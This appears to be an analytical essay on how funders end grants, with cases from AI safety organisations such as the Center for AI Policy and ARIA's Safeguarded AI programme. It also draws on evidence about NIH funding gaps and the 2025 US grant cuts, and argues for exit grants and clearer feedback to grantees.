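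The center's strong case for itself did not change the reader's mind, because the funders could see the same case and still declined. On this reasoning, achievements the funders already know about can't help much, and only new information about why they declined can. The reader suggested that a funder could state publicly that it had no important reason for declining, as a grantmaker had once done about Lightcone. Green-Lowe replied that funders had offered no specific criticisms. Green-Lowe would probably have accepted a funder's judgment if the funder had named people the center had offended or explained why the center's proposals were unrealistic.

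Refusals from several funders are stronger evidence against an applicant when the funders decide independently. Suppose half of all applicants deserve money, and a well-informed funder turns away 30 percent of the good ones and 80 percent of the bad ones. After one refusal, the chance that an applicant is good falls from 50 to 27 percent. After three independent refusals it is 5 percent, and after eight it is less than a tenth of 1 percent. But if seven of those eight funders just followed the first, the chance should still be 27 percent.

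The eight funders that refused the center clearly did not each judge its work independently. Some said they had heard from third parties that it was not a good use of money. Others had stopped believing in politics as a way to make AI safer, a reason that wasn't specific to the center. The Long-Term Future Fund had sent a form rejection, and when Green-Lowe later asked one of its managers for an opinion, the manager didn't know enough about the center to have a strong view. Even at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one evaluator admitted to relying mainly on what people in Washington said.

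One of the center's co-founders left in spring 2024, less than a year after the center started, and his departure may have influenced several funders at once. A reader guessed that donors had trusted him personally and lost confidence when he left. Green-Lowe agreed, and thought funders had given his departure far too much weight. They had some reason to take it seriously, since a co-founder knows an organization from the inside, but they should have treated it as a single piece of evidence, however many of them heard about it.

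Grantmakers know about this danger. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes anonymized cases, mostly from work at the Long-Term Future Fund. Some donors supported projects because they were confident the fund would back the projects too and they could pay faster, but the fund had already rejected several of them. In another case, Linch was looking into some worrying signs about an applicant when a different funder gave them money, apparently without making the same checks. The worries turned out to be unfounded. Donors who ignore refusals will therefore sometimes fund projects that others had good reason to avoid, though always following refusals would mean missing some good projects.

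*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a 2026 guide for new grantmakers, calls adverse selection extremely important and warns that a donor who rates a project more highly than other donors do has probably overrated it. That is good advice for a donor choosing among many projects, but if every donor follows it, a group that one influential funder misjudges may never be reconsidered. Some donors deliberately look for such groups. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, by someone who gave away money through Manifund, describes choosing projects that other funders might have overlooked, including two that Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on.

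A public appeal is therefore a poor substitute for a last grant. The center was honest to name the eight funders that had declined, but each name gave a cautious reader another reason not to donate. The center also asked with only 30 days left, so a donor had no time to investigate and might pay for an organization that closed anyway. Green-Lowe later conceded that the center perhaps should have approached the public sooner.

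### Does a funder owe a weak grantee a last grant?

Public lists show no grants to the center from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, so they apparently had no support to wind down. Any duty to pay for a gradual exit fell on the center's earlier donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the only institution publicly known to have funded both nonprofits. That fund awards grants through competitive rounds, so a past grantee can fail to win the next one without anyone at the fund having decided to end its support.

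Staff have the best claim to a last grant. They may have done their jobs well in an organization that hired or planned badly, and at the center they had accepted below-market pay. Three more months of funding would have let them look for work while earning a salary. Some unfinished work is also worth more than it would cost to finish. Even a funder who thought the center should close could have had reason to pay for follow-up on its fifteen legislative proposals, which would have taken far less effort than writing new ones.

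A last grant might also encourage other people to start organizations. Someone thinking of leaving a secure job to found a nonprofit can accept that it may fail, but may be put off by the prospect of dismissing ten people with a month's notice. Founders would need to know about the policy in advance, because an unexpected payment helps the staff of a closing organization but can't have influenced anyone's decision to start one.

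But the money for a last grant would otherwise go to better work. Stein-Perlman (2026) compares projects with a funder's bar, the value it expects from its marginal dollar. Giving $1 million to a project worth ten times the bar, instead of one at the bar, adds $9 million of value. Rejecting a $1 million request from a project at half the bar, or funding one at one and a half times the bar, adds only $500,000.

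The same arithmetic gives the cost of a last grant, using invented percentages. If Arkose was worth 90 percent of a funder's bar, spending $100,000 to close it well would have meant giving up the equivalent of $10,000 of good work elsewhere. If the center was worth half the bar, funding three months of its full budget, about $400,000, would have meant giving up the equivalent of $200,000. A last grant therefore costs little for a group that narrowly misses the bar, but a lot for a much weaker one. Money for lobbying was also unusually scarce, and Open Philanthropy told the center that there weren't enough donors for all the groups doing great work.

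A last grant can also keep a weak organization going when it should close. Green-Lowe believed that nearly every position at the center was essential, so six more months of unrestricted money would probably have gone to lobbying and looking for more donors. That might have rescued the center, but a funder convinced the center was weak would have paid for six months of work it didn't want, and if the search for donors had failed, the center would have closed just as suddenly.

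Finally, grantees may come to expect a payment when support ends, and so save less. Funders may also be less willing to try new groups if each failure costs them extra. But the direct expense is modest. Three months' pay at the end of a two-year grant adds 12.5 percent to its cost, and if a third of grantees needed it, total spending would rise by about 4 percent.

A past funder should usually give even a weak grantee a small last grant to pay staff for two or three months while they finish or hand over the most valuable work. The funder and grantee should agree beforehand that the money is for closing, a reasonable exception to the usual advice to make last grants flexible. If the funder gave clear warning at least six months ahead, it owes the grantee much less, because staff have had time to prepare. If the funder refused to renew because of fraud or serious misconduct, it owes the organization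 nothing, though it may still want to help innocent employees directly.

### Should funders explain a refusal?

Green-Lowe later published several of the rejection emails. Open Philanthropy explained its decision more fully than the complaint about missing feedback suggests. It praised the center's policy ideas but doubted its political skill, and judged its lobbying record too weak for the especially high bar it applied to 501(c)(4) groups. Longview wrote that the center was doing good work but that Longview's donors had more promising opportunities than they could fund. Macroscopic Ventures sent a few sentences and gave no reason.

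Even Open Philanthropy left out a standard that the center could have aimed for. Green-Lowe wanted to know how many meetings, media mentions or changes to bills a funder would expect for $2 million, and might have turned down the work in 2023 if the answer had been unrealistic. Green-Lowe had previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which a program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged. Programs could largely predict from such scores whether they would keep their funding.

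AI safety funders rely much more on judgment. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, others could add their own scores, and the average decided the result, which an applicant could not have predicted. But lobbying is harder to score than housing, because a good meeting with a congressional aide may have no visible effect for years. One grantmaker worried that groups would schedule hundreds of pointless meetings if a funder counted them. Green-Lowe responded by proposing to score the quality of meetings as well, but this would bring back much of the judgment the points were supposed to replace.

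Linch gave several reasons not to publish explanations. They may contain private information, take a long time to write, provoke anger, and discourage good applicants who fear public criticism. They can also start the kind of cascade that harmed the center, if other funders treat one subjective opinion as settled. These are strong arguments against publishing every rejection, and some of Linch's examples, such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data, could not go on a website.

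Most of these objections apply much less to telling the applicant privately. A private email can't start a cascade unless someone passes it on, and it doesn't embarrass anyone publicly. Writing one still takes time, which is a problem for a fund that receives 90 applications a month, as the Long-Term Future Fund did in early 2023, but far fewer come from people it already supports. Perhaps the most common reason for rejection among Linch's examples was that an earlier grant had produced mediocre results. A funder can write that in one sentence, and a past grantee needs that explanation more than a new applicant does.

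Under a sensible rule, funders would explain every non-renewal privately and let the grantee decide whether to share the explanation. If other funders asked, the original funder could also tell them whether it had investigated the group closely, turned it down for lack of money, or never looked at it. That would reveal nothing confidential and would keep other funders from giving a form letter as much weight as a careful investigation.

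Early feedback is more useful than a detailed rejection. Open Philanthropy wrote of its "continued sense" that the center's strengths didn't match its activities, so the funder's doubts were probably not new. Discussing them frankly before January 2025 could have persuaded the center to stop hiring, but by May the funder could only have explained why the money had run out.

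## Is a project easier to stop than an organization?

The Center for AI Policy and Arkose each did essentially one kind of work, so when funders decided against that work, the whole organization closed. Larger groups often pursue several lines of research, and one can fail while the others do well. A funder can usually stop one project more easily than it can leave a whole organization. But when the organization itself wants to drop a failed project, it can do so more easily with general support than with project grants.

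### One failed line under two kinds of funding

Suppose an organization has three research lines: testing AI models for dangerous abilities, studying how the models work internally, and drafting policy. Each line costs $500,000 a year for its own staff and computing. The organization also spends $300,000 a year on shared costs, such as a director, an accountant and an office, for a total of $1.8 million. Three funders each give a project grant of $600,000 a year, which pays for one line and a third of the shared costs.

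After two years, the research on how models work internally has produced nothing useful. Its funder lets the grant lapse and the team leaves. Income falls to $1.2 million, but costs fall only to $1.3 million, because the director, the accountant and the office cost as much as before. The organization now loses $100,000 a year, even though its other two lines of work are doing well and their funders are happy.

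Now suppose one funder gives the organization $1.8 million a year in general support. The director can close the failed line of work without asking anyone and spend its $500,000 on something better. A good engineer from that team can start testing models the following week, and the shared costs are still covered.

The funder has less control over an organization's failed line of work, because it doesn't fund that line separately and so can't let it lapse. If it considers only full renewal or a complete exit, it must either risk another $500,000 a year on failed work or end $1.0 million of good work. Renewal is usually the better choice, but then the failed line continues until the director closes it. Before deciding, the funder also has to judge the management, the finances and all three lines, which takes much more staff time than reviewing one project. Staff time was the largest AI safety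 funder's scarcest resource in 2026.

A funder can also reduce general support without ending it. If the funder cuts the grant to $1.3 million, the organization can close the failed line of work and break even. But the director decides which line to close, and may protect the failed one out of loyalty to its staff.

| What happens to the funding | Yearly income | Yearly costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
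| Project grant lapses and the team leaves | $1.2M | $1.3M | $0.1M short |
| Project grant lapses but the team stays | $1.2M | $1.8M | $0.6M short |
| General support continues, failed line closes | $1.8M | $1.3M | $0.5M for new work |
| General support falls by $0.5M, one line closes | $1.3M | $1.3M | breaks even |
| General support ends, two good lines remain | none | $1.3M | $1.3M short |

Funders can also narrow their support before ending it. Open Philanthropy stopped paying for Lightcone's programs other than LessWrong before it stopped funding Lightcone altogether. A grantee whose funder starts funding only some of its programs should probably treat this as an early warning and look for other money.

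### Stranded shared costs

The $100,000 of expenses that the lapsed grant used to cover is a stranded cost, one that remains after the income that paid for it has gone. The departing funder may think it has stopped $600,000 of spending on a failed project, when it has stopped only $500,000 and left others to pay the rest.

The two remaining funders could each raise their grants by $50,000. They may well refuse, because the organization now looks less efficient. Its shared costs are now 30 percent of the direct cost of research, up from 20 percent, even though it spends no more on administration. A funder that caps its contribution to shared costs at 20 percent would pay $600,000 for its line, as before, and the gap would remain.

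The organization can cut some shared costs, for example by moving to a smaller office when its lease ends, but it can hardly cut its director's job by a third. A reserve of $200,000 would cover the gap for two years. If a second grant lapsed at the same time, income would fall to $600,000 against costs of $800,000, and the reserve would last only one year. Three funders can therefore close an organization without meaning to, even if each makes a sensible decision about the one project it funds.

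A cheap remedy is for a departing project funder to keep paying its part of the shared costs for one more year. In the example, that costs $100,000, which adds about 8 percent to a two-year grant of $1.2 million. The organization would have a year to start a new third line or shrink its office. The funder should put this in the original agreement, because a director who can count on the money has less reason to keep a failed line going to cover the rent.

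### What it costs to admit a failure

Suppose that halfway through a two-year project grant, the director realizes a line of research has failed, and the funder doesn't know yet. If the director tells the funder, the organization may lose $600,000 a year and the team may lose their jobs. Once the team has left, the rest of the organization is $100,000 a year worse off. If the director says nothing, the team keeps working until the grant ends, and $500,000 goes to research that nobody at the organization believes in.

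The terms of the grant make this worse, because the director needs the funder's permission to spend the remaining money on a better idea. A funder can remove much of the problem by promising in advance to let teams that report a failure early propose another use for the balance. The grantee then loses little during the grant by reporting honestly, though the report may still affect renewal.

With general support, the director can close the failed line of research without admitting the failure to anyone. The organization loses no income and frees $500,000 for other work. Telling the funder is riskier, because the funder might conclude that the organization chooses its research badly and withdraw all $1.8 million. If the chance of that is one in three, the expected loss is $600,000, the same as the certain loss of one project grant.

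Most funders would probably be far less likely than that to leave over one failed line of work out of three. But the director may fear even a 10 percent chance, because losing all its funding would close the organization, while losing one project grant would not. General support therefore makes failed work easy to stop, but it may not make a director more willing to discuss it. The director can leave it out of the next annual report, and researchers elsewhere may repeat the mistake. Grantees may be more or less candid than this incentive suggests.

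### Do restrictions change what an organization does?

One objection to this comparison is that money is fungible. Suppose the same organization gets $600,000 restricted to its research on how models work internally, and $1.2 million in general support from other donors. The restricted grant lapses, but the director still believes in the research, so the director pays for it from the general support and closes the policy project, which the funder had not meant to stop.

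The same thing can happen at the start. If the organization would have spent $500,000 on a line and $100,000 on its share of the office anyway, a $600,000 grant restricted to those purposes frees $600,000 of the organization's other money, so the funder is in effect paying for whatever the director would have funded next. A restriction changes the budget only when the grant is larger than what the organization would otherwise have spent on the restricted purpose.

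The objection is correct for organizations with plenty of unrestricted money, but not for one funded entirely by project grants, like the organization in the first example, because its director has no free money to move. A director also can't reassign staff as easily as money. A policy team cannot take over research on how AI models work internally, so a director who closes a good line of work to save a failing one has to dismiss good people, and may also lose the donors who liked their work.

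Even when restricting a grant to one line of work doesn't change the organization's budget, it gives the funder a separate report on that work and a date for deciding whether to continue funding it. A funder could get both from a general support grant by asking for a short annual account of each line of work. That would keep most of the information without preventing the organization from moving staff between them.

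Restrictions are weakest as protection for a donor's reputation, as Dustin Moskovitz found in the Chesa Boudin case.

### ARIA's plan for an £18 million award

ARIA, a British research agency, divided its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme into stages and later changed its plans. The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to keep a powerful AI model in a secure facility and use it to design narrower systems, such as a controller for an electricity grid. Each system would come with a mathematical guarantee, for instance that the chance of a blackout would stay below an agreed limit, provided the model of the grid was accurate.

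The programme had three lines of work. Teams in the first were to build software for writing such models and checking proofs about them. The second was machine learning, in which an organization would train frontier AI to help write the models and find the proofs. Teams in the third would apply the results in areas such as energy and healthcare.

ARIA was already looking for the machine learning organization in August 2024 (ARIA, 2024). It wanted a British body with a diverse board, partly because the technology could be dangerous in the wrong hands. ARIA later specified a nonprofit and ruled out companies and universities as direct hosts. It planned to award £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget.

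ARIA's April call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), set out a two-phase process. In the first phase, up to five teams would share £1 million, and each would have the equivalent of one or two full-time people for three and a half months to write a full proposal. ARIA would then choose one organization for the £18 million. It hoped this would give more teams time to think and make the large award less risky. Teams without first-phase funding could still compete, and ARIA warned that it might choose nobody if it wasn't confident in any applicant.

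In its June call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA asked for a proposal of 30 to 50 pages that answered five technical questions and nine about the organization. Applicants also had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA made its award. Ideally, they would also include letters from people who would join the staff. Proposals were due on October 1, 2025.

ARIA also asked applicants to predict their progress over two years, taking into account general improvements in AI. So it knew that AI companies might produce the same capabilities first.

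### Stopping just before the deadline

As the deadline approached, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant. For a year, each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR showed the same trend. He now thought many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to fund would soon exist without ARIA's help.

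Dalrymple had not considered that ARIA could abandon the selection so late until the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call, according to an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025).

If ARIA really expected to choose nobody, stopping early was better for almost everyone. Applicants could stop working on their unfinished proposals, and reviewers avoided several weeks of work. ARIA had committed about £1 million to the first phase, and had no reason to spend another £18 million just because the competition was nearly over.

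The forecast behind the decision also looks reasonable. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals the following May, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cited a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 programming tasks, each of which required software that provably met a specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in one programming language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. However, the benchmark covers only part of the cancelled work, because building an accurate mathematical model of a power grid or a hospital is a different problem from proving something about a program.

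Faster AI progress is a weaker reason for giving up the other half of the plan, a new nonprofit with unusually strong governance and security, because AI companies had no reason to create such an institution even if they could supply the capabilities. ARIA has partly answered this objection. The programme had allowed for the possibility that dangerous AI would be kept out of general use, and ARIA decided in early 2026 that events had ruled this out. Keeping one set of powerful tools secure is less useful when the public can already use similar ones, though the nonprofit could still have been valuable as a model for other organizations.

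### What happened to the teams and the money

The awards may have been smaller than the £200,000 each that five teams would have received from an equal split of £1 million. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists two three-month awards in the Safeguarded AI programme from July 2025: £99,975 for the Manufacturing Technology Centre and £106,750 for a company called Recursive Safeguarding. Their length and dates fit the first phase, though the list does not give the phase or the line of work.

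ARIA's accounts of the cancellation do not cover what happened to the teams afterwards, so it is unclear whether they found other money, joined other projects or broke up. Three-month awards signed in mid-July would have ended in mid-October, so these teams probably had only a few weeks' notice. But ARIA had never promised them income beyond those three months. The £18 million award was due to start in early 2026, so even the winner would have had to support itself for more than two months.

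The cancellation also ended any pledges a team had collected from other funders toward the required £3.6 million, because those pledges depended on ARIA's award. Each team lost a chance at a total of at least £21.6 million.

ARIA could fairly say it had warned teams that it might fund nobody, but that warning was about proposals not being good enough, not about ARIA withdrawing the competition before the deadline. Two more months of pay for all five teams would have been a generous but reasonable exit grant. At the budgeted rate, it would have cost about £570,000, or 3 percent of the money ARIA no longer had to spend. Teams could have used the time to publish their plans or approach other funders.

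ARIA kept the £18 million in the programme and moved it to the work on software tools, according to *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's new statement of the programme's aims from May 2026. Ammann had by then succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser.

Within ARIA, the programme's budget worked much like general support. When one line of work lost its purpose, the director could close it and spend the money on another. The first-phase teams had project funding and could not do this. The director's freedom to move money may help explain why Dalrymple could say so openly that a line of his own programme was no longer worth funding, since the programme kept its money. This failure was also easier to admit than most because it was caused by other people's progress.

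Cancelling the research line disrupted other teams' plans in a way that no budget would show. The teams building tools were supposed to agree their requirements with the machine learning organization by May 2026 and hand over maintenance of their code to it in late summer 2027. The code now needs another maintainer. Ammann listed the maintenance and governance of the tools after the programme ends as an open question. Research lines can depend on each other even when each has its own contract, so a funder that wants to stop one should first ask the teams working on the others what they were expecting from it.

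### A gentler ending for the applications work

ARIA had also planned the applications line in two phases. Under the plan published on Find a Tender, the British government's website for public contracts, teams would first study what users needed, and an estimated two to four groups would then advance to significant funding. Nine teams were at work by April 2025, including two led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

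In early 2026, ARIA dropped the second phase and moved the line's focus to cybersecurity. It let all first-phase projects run to their scheduled end and considered extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress, according to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*. Nobody lost money already promised, but the nine teams lost an average chance of 22 to 44 percent of winning a much larger grant.

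Some of them had more to fall back on than others. HASH, a start-up, had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. It also had a contract in the same programme worth about £3 million over 30 months, apparently for software tools. A university group with only a first-phase project would have been much more vulnerable.

ARIA planned much larger awards for software tools than for the machine learning proposals. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*, it offered £14.2 million to an expected three to six teams, an average of about £2.4 million or more each. A team with that much money can hire people and build something, which is hard to do with three and a half months of pay.

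### Changing the target every eight weeks

ARIA staged its cybersecurity work differently. It planned to pay each team roughly £2.5–3.5 million to build important software and prove that it is secure, working in eight-week cycles that ARIA calls sprints. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, then outside specialists spend a week trying to break into it. In the last week, the team studies the specialists' report and chooses its next target, which ARIA must approve.

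The first projects were due to start on September 1, 2026, and the programme's work ends in November 2027, leaving time for about seven sprints after breaks for workshops and reporting. ARIA chose eight projects and gave them £22 million in total. Its funding page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, still invites applications, and ARIA reviews them every quarter.

A £3 million award over 15 months comes to about £370,000 per sprint, so a badly chosen target should waste at most about that much before the team has to reconsider. ARIA pays the team partly to find weaknesses and change targets, so the team doesn't have to hide a bad choice to keep its money. The arrangement offers some of the freedom of general support, with the regular, specific reports of a project grant.

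ARIA must approve each new target, so a team cannot act on its own judgment alone, as it could with general support. Eight weeks also suits software much better than research on how AI models work internally. A hostile expert can test software in days, but a research team may need a year to learn whether an idea is any good. The projects began too recently to show whether teams abandon weak targets.

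### Is it worth paying in stages?

Staging is good value for the funder when the first stage is small. ARIA's first phase cost up to £1 million, and the award that was to follow was £18 million. If the £18 million would have been wasted on a bad choice, the first phase was worth its cost as long as there was more than about a 6 percent chance that ARIA would decide to stop.

ARIA designed this phase to compare well-developed proposals, but it stopped before the deadline for submitting them. The phase helped instead by giving ARIA several months to watch AI improve before it committed the money. ARIA could have had the same delay without paying five teams. It could also have made the award in April with a right to cancel, though cancelling then would have meant dismissing staff it had just encouraged someone to hire.

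Researchers bear most of the burden of staging. Someone with a secure job is unlikely to leave it for three and a half months of pay and a one-in-five chance of more, so a short first stage favors people who have savings or whose employers can lend them out. Five teams of one or two people also spend a combined one and a half to three years of skilled labor on that stage, mostly writing proposals, of which ARIA could fund only one.

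Staged funding can also distort the research. A team that will lose its funding unless it has results by a set date has good reason to choose easy questions. It also has the most to lose from admitting a failure just before that date, which is when the funder most needs to know. With general support, a director could stop the same failed line of research months earlier and start something else. Staging is therefore most useful when the funder doubts that the grantee would stop by itself. Funders are more likely to have this doubt about a new team than about an organization that has already closed failed projects.

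A funder can reduce these problems by discussing targets with a team often, perhaps every two months, but deciding on funding only about once a year and giving several months' notice if it won't renew. For a large award to an organization that doesn't exist yet, a paid first phase still makes sense. The funder should then say in advance which outside events would lead it to cancel, and set aside two months of pay for each team in case it does.

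## What does the end of funding do to staff and unfinished work?

Funders seldom check what happens to people they have stopped paying. In American biomedical research, many universities keep detailed records of everyone whose pay comes from a federal grant. Economists have linked those records to tax data to find out where lab workers went when grant money was late.

### Labs that waited for a renewal

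The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Its standard research grant, the R01, typically supports a lab for four or five years, after which the head of the lab can apply to renew it. Sometimes the renewal starts weeks or months after the old grant runs out. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) compared staff at labs that had a gap of more than 30 days with staff at labs that didn't.

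NIH eventually renewed every grant in the comparison. This matters because labs that NIH rejects may be weaker, and their staff might have had worse careers even with steady funding. The economists also used difference-in-differences. They measured how each group's outcomes changed from before the old grant expired to after, then subtracted one change from the other to remove any difference between the groups that was constant over time.

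In labs that depended on a single R01 grant, a funding interruption raised the probability that someone was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points. The share of people not working in the United States also rose in labs without an interruption, as students graduated and contracts ended. The extra 3 points made the rise 40 percent larger, which implies an increase of 7 or 8 points without an interruption and 10 or 11 with one.

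For a lab of ten people, that is about one extra person without a US job for every three interruptions. The figure leaves out people who found other work in the US, such as a postdoc who left the lab for a drug company, even if the new job had little to do with the old research.

About half of the extra people appear to have left the country permanently, and they became about 90 percent less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the US earned about 20 percent less than peers from labs without a funding gap. Trainees (graduate students and postdocs) were the most likely to end up out of work. Staff who were neither trainees nor professors lost the most pay, about 34 percent. Professors' employment didn't suffer, probably because their universities protected their jobs.

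Tham and colleagues found no such effect in labs with several grants, and found that long gaps did no more harm than short ones. This may be because people decide whether to leave around when the grant runs out, when nobody can tell them how long the wait will be. If missed pay were the whole problem, long gaps should have done more harm. A funder that knows a renewal is six weeks away may prevent much of the damage by telling the grantee so.

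The main weakness of the design is that NIH doesn't delay renewals at random. A lab that had to apply twice may already have been in decline, and its staff may have started leaving for that reason. The method removes lasting differences between labs but not a decline that began shortly before the renewal. However, some labs with several grants were presumably declining too, and their staff did not leave in unusual numbers.

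### Why other money protects people

A lab with two grants can pay a postdoc from the second while it waits for the first. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research*, a 2026 commentary, notes that established researchers usually have several grants and can absorb a temporary loss, while most new ones depend on their first R01, so even a short delay can stop their experiments and cause skilled people to leave. Part of this difference is probably because labs with several grants tend to be larger and have better-connected leaders, so adding a small second grant probably wouldn't make a nonprofit as safe as those labs.

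Savings should work much the same way, though this is an inference from a study of grants. An organization with three months of spending in reserve can promise its staff three months of pay whatever the funder decides. The promise has to come before the old grant ends, because by then some people will have accepted other jobs.

The funder can also provide the reserve itself. This would suit the Coefficient Giving grantees whose renewals were delayed only by a shortage of grantmakers, since they were in nearly the same position as the interrupted NIH labs. Suppose a five-person group that spends $50,000 a month has an 80 percent chance of renewal, but the funder needs three more months to decide. A bridge grant of $150,000 would keep everyone employed. If the funder renews, it can subtract the $150,000 from the new grant. If it doesn't, the money serves as an exit grant, giving the group three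 paid months in which to close. The expected extra cost is $30,000. The funder has to tell the group at the start that this may be its last grant, or the staff will reasonably take it as a sign that renewal is coming.

Other funders are much less help when many grantees lose money at once. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation rescinded two grants for GenderMag, a method for finding gender bias in software, a few weeks after approving the project's latest annual report. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes how researchers who had lost such grants turned to private foundations and overwhelmed them. Some researchers then changed their topics to keep paying their students.

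### What the American cuts add

The GenderMag cancellation was one of many. Since March 2025 the US government has terminated, frozen or disrupted nearly 5,800 NIH grants, according to an estimate by the watchdog Grant Witness in The Wall Street Journal (2026). Court orders and settlements have helped restore about 4,550 of them, almost four fifths, but universities had already laid off staff and cancelled projects. As with the late renewals, staff often did not return after the funding was restored.

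A lab can lose staff quickly when its funding stops. In April 2025, the government froze a $7 million grant to Joan Brugge's breast cancer lab at Harvard, along with virtually all other federal research money at the university. Brugge told the people who depended on the grant that their salaries were no longer guaranteed, and some others lost federal fellowships. *NIH Grant Disruptions Slow Down Breast Cancer Research*, from KFF Health News, reports that the lab lost seven of its 18 staff.

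Surveys suggest that Brugge's experience was common, but they don't show how common. The Boston Globe and a polling firm emailed nearly 4,000 NIH-funded scientists in Massachusetts, and about 370 answered, according to MassINC Polling Group's *MPG partners with The Boston Globe to survey NIH grantees in Massachusetts*. One third of those who answered had laid off workers, and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad, according to Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia*. Scientists who had just laid someone off had more reason to reply. If none of the scientists who didn't reply had laid anyone off, the share among everyone emailed would be about 3 percent.

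A national survey by the health news site STAT gave broadly similar results. More than a quarter of respondents had laid off lab members and more than two in five had cancelled research, according to the Partnership to End Addiction's summary. *13 Percent of NIH Researchers Reported That Their Labs Lost Researchers* (Ostertag, 2026) reports another STAT finding, that 13 percent of respondents' labs had lost people to other countries because of the funding changes.

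Mastej, Do and Salles (2025) got a much better response rate in *The ship is going down and we are powerless*, with 277 of 490 faculty members in NIH training programs completing their survey in the early summer of 2025. Only about a third thought they would be at least somewhat likely to choose science again if they were graduate students now. One respondent was closing a lab after more than 20 years, and another had avoided layoffs by using internal university money. Neither the respondents nor the researchers were neutral, since the respondents had all enrolled earlier in a study of sexual harassment for which NIH had since terminated the researchers' grant.

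Young scientists' plans changed even faster than their jobs did. For *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine, from 770 labs at 134 institutions (Agarwal, *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*). Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. The share who thought they were likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. But the survey took place in March 2025, at a frightening time, and many people who say they might leave a career never do.

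Layoff counts also miss jobs that are never created. *Existential dread* (Sundstrom, Olivant and Brewe, 2026) reports a survey in which one physics professor had decided to take no new students or postdocs that year because there might not be money to see them through. More than half of the 54 professors who answered reported harm to their research, even though all 54 had private foundation awards worth up to $1.3 million over five years. A professor with a second funder may be able to keep the current team but still not feel safe adding to it.

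Sundstrom and colleagues also surveyed 96 graduate students and postdocs and 104 undergraduates. Across all the groups, people who described the effects in their own words most often mentioned insecure jobs and lost or uncertain funding. Only a few mentioned delayed projects, and none mentioned publishing less. But the survey took place within a year of the first cuts, and physicists can keep publishing old results for a year or two after new work stops. The students and postdocs had all registered for conferences for women and gender minorities, so they don't represent physics as a whole.

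Some of the other evidence is weaker still. *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain* (Dzurilla, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) had 142 usable responses, and about two thirds of respondents said delayed or cancelled funding was affecting their current careers. *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions* (Hammond, Flores and colleagues, 2026) had 30 responses, from people reached through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts.

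All these surveys describe a government cutting funding for whole fields while tightening immigration rules. An AI safety funder ending its support for one group is a much milder event, and the late NIH renewals are a better guide to its effects. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund is a closer parallel to the government cuts.

### From biomedical labs to AI safety groups

A small AI safety nonprofit is in several ways more fragile than a university lab with one grant. When the renewal of an R01 (a standard NIH research grant) is late, the professor still has a job and an office, and the university may lend the lab money. A nonprofit director's salary usually comes from the same grants that pay the rest of the staff, so the person who would have to rebuild the team may also need to look for work.

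The nonprofit also risks a funding gap more often. Over ten years, a lab on five-year grants needs one renewal, while a nonprofit on two-year grants needs four. If each renewal were equally likely to arrive late, the nonprofit would have four times as many gaps on average.

The end of funding is hardest on individuals with short grants. Money from Lightcone Commons can take about seven months to arrive. To be sure of avoiding a gap, someone on a six-month grant would have to apply for the next grant a month before starting the current one, with no results to show. Most people will instead apply halfway through and look for a job at the same time.

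People who can build AI systems have other good job options. A summary of research on universities and AI talent from the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics center at the University of Chicago, describes young researchers moving to large established firms, with more of their knowledge going into patents and less into open science. An engineer who leaves an AI safety nonprofit will probably find work faster than a biology postdoc, and may well earn more, so the NIH figures for lost jobs and pay are likely too high for this group.

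The loss to the nonprofit may be greater for the same reason. A biologist with few other offers might wait three months for the lab's grant to come through, while an engineer with an offer from an AI company has to answer within a week or two. That engineer would look like a success by the measures Tham and colleagues used. The engineer may go on doing safety research, but the company will decide what to study and how much to publish. Someone whose job was to criticize AI companies in public can't easily keep doing that while working for one.

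The office managers, event organizers and accountants that AI safety groups also depend on don't have this cushion. They are the nearest equivalent to the lab workers who lost a third of their pay. An exit plan designed only for researchers will tend to help the people who need it least.

Visas limit how long some staff can wait for their organization to find another funder. An employee on an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A typical grant application takes much longer, so hardly anyone in this position can wait. Visas may also help explain why so many of the NIH trainees left the United States.

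The 60 days generally begin when the employment ends, regardless of when the employee was warned. Paying such an employee for three more months of real work, such as writing up results, would therefore give them about five months to find another job, while paying the same sum as severance would usually leave only two. Because the form of the last payment can matter more than its size for foreign staff, a funder can ask the director which employees depend on a visa.

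### What happens to the work

For *Science Shattered*, ProPublica contacted more than 500 researchers whose NIH grants the government had terminated in early 2025, and over 150 responded. More than 70 said they couldn't continue their projects, and at least 30 had to end clinical research or a trial abruptly. Those with the worst losses were probably the most eager to reply, and some will have got their grants back since. Their accounts still show which kinds of work survive an interruption.

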